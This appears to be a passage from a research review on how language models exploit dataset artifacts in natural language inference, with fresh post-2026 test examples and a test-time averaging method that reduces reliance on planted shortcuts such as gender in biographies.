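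Clues in the hypothesis explain the results better than memorisation does, at least for three of the open models. When the nouns were removed, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on examples that a hypothesis-only classifier could solve than on the others. When everything except nouns and verbs was removed, including words such as "not", it lost more on these examples than on the others. GPT-4o and the other commercially hosted models did not show this pattern on MultiNLI, so memorisation remains possible for them.

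For a cleaner test, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis created new examples from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5 wrote 168 hypotheses in MultiNLI's style and 148 under instructions to avoid its best-known clues. Volunteers checked the labels. The table shows the range across models:

| Input | Measure | MultiNLI style | Known clues avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete sentences | Accuracy | 98–100% | 93–98% |
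| Nouns removed | Performance kept | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Only nouns and verbs | Performance kept | 42–59% | 62–74% |

With nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MultiNLI-style examples. This advantage reversed in the seven models tested with only nouns and verbs. Memorization cannot explain the difference, because these examples could not have been in any model's training data. Evidently, all eight models can use the clues when other information is missing.

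Larger pretrained models do not seem to need the artifacts when the sentences are complete. Accuracy was only about three points lower, on average, on the examples written to avoid clues. On MultiNLI itself, OLMo 3 32B scored 93.6% on the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier could solve and 87.4% on the rest. The same gap was more than 20 points for the 2018 models on SNLI. The datasets differ, but the smaller gap is consistent with less dependence on artifacts.

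The new examples have weaknesses. They are easy, most have a label from only one volunteer, and the hypotheses without the known clues tend to be longer. Another weakness is that language models wrote the hypotheses. The hypothesis-only BERT model that Proebsting and Poliak trained on human-written SNLI data classified GPT-4's hypotheses more accurately (88%) than other human-written ones (72%). The MultiNLI-style examples may therefore contain stronger clues than MultiNLI, and instructions to avoid the known clues may not have removed the others.

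### Removing a shortcut at test time

If a model still uses a known shortcut, averaging its predictions over edited inputs can reduce the effect without retraining, as in the planted-shortcut experiments of Matton and colleagues. The averaged prediction is

f(x) = Σ w_s · M(x_s).

Here x_s is the input edited to have shortcut value s, M is the model's predicted probability, and the weights w_s add up to one.

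In the biographies task, 95% of the attorneys in the training data had one gender and 95% of the paralegals had the other. Suppose that, gender aside, a biography suggests a 70% probability that the person is an attorney. A model that has learned the correlation exactly would assign a probability of 98% if the biography has the gender typical of attorneys, and 11% if it has the other. The unweighted average of these two probabilities is 54%.

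Matton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, fixed weights rank the examples in the best possible order. But the probabilities can still be wrong. In this example, the average is 54% instead of 70%. The ideal weights are the shares of each gender among training biographies with the same job-related content. Here they are 68% and 32%, which brings the prediction back to 70%.

Test-time users usually can't see the training data, so Matton and colleagues estimate the weights from the probability the model assigns to each edited text. This works best if fine-tuning taught the model to predict the whole text and not only the label. In that setting, estimated weights reduced the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes on the biographies from 0.176 to 0.051. A combined method uses equal weights if it finds signs that the estimated weights are unreliable.

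Averaging also helped models without fine-tuning. With equal weights, the chance that they ranked a random correct maths solution above a random wrong one rose from 11% to 61%. On the biographies, the corresponding figure rose from 76% to 79%.

The method requires edits that change the shortcut without changing the correct answer. Such edits are easy to make when the shortcut is an opinion added to the end of a maths problem, but much harder when it is a word such as "nobody", which is part of the hypothesis's meaning.
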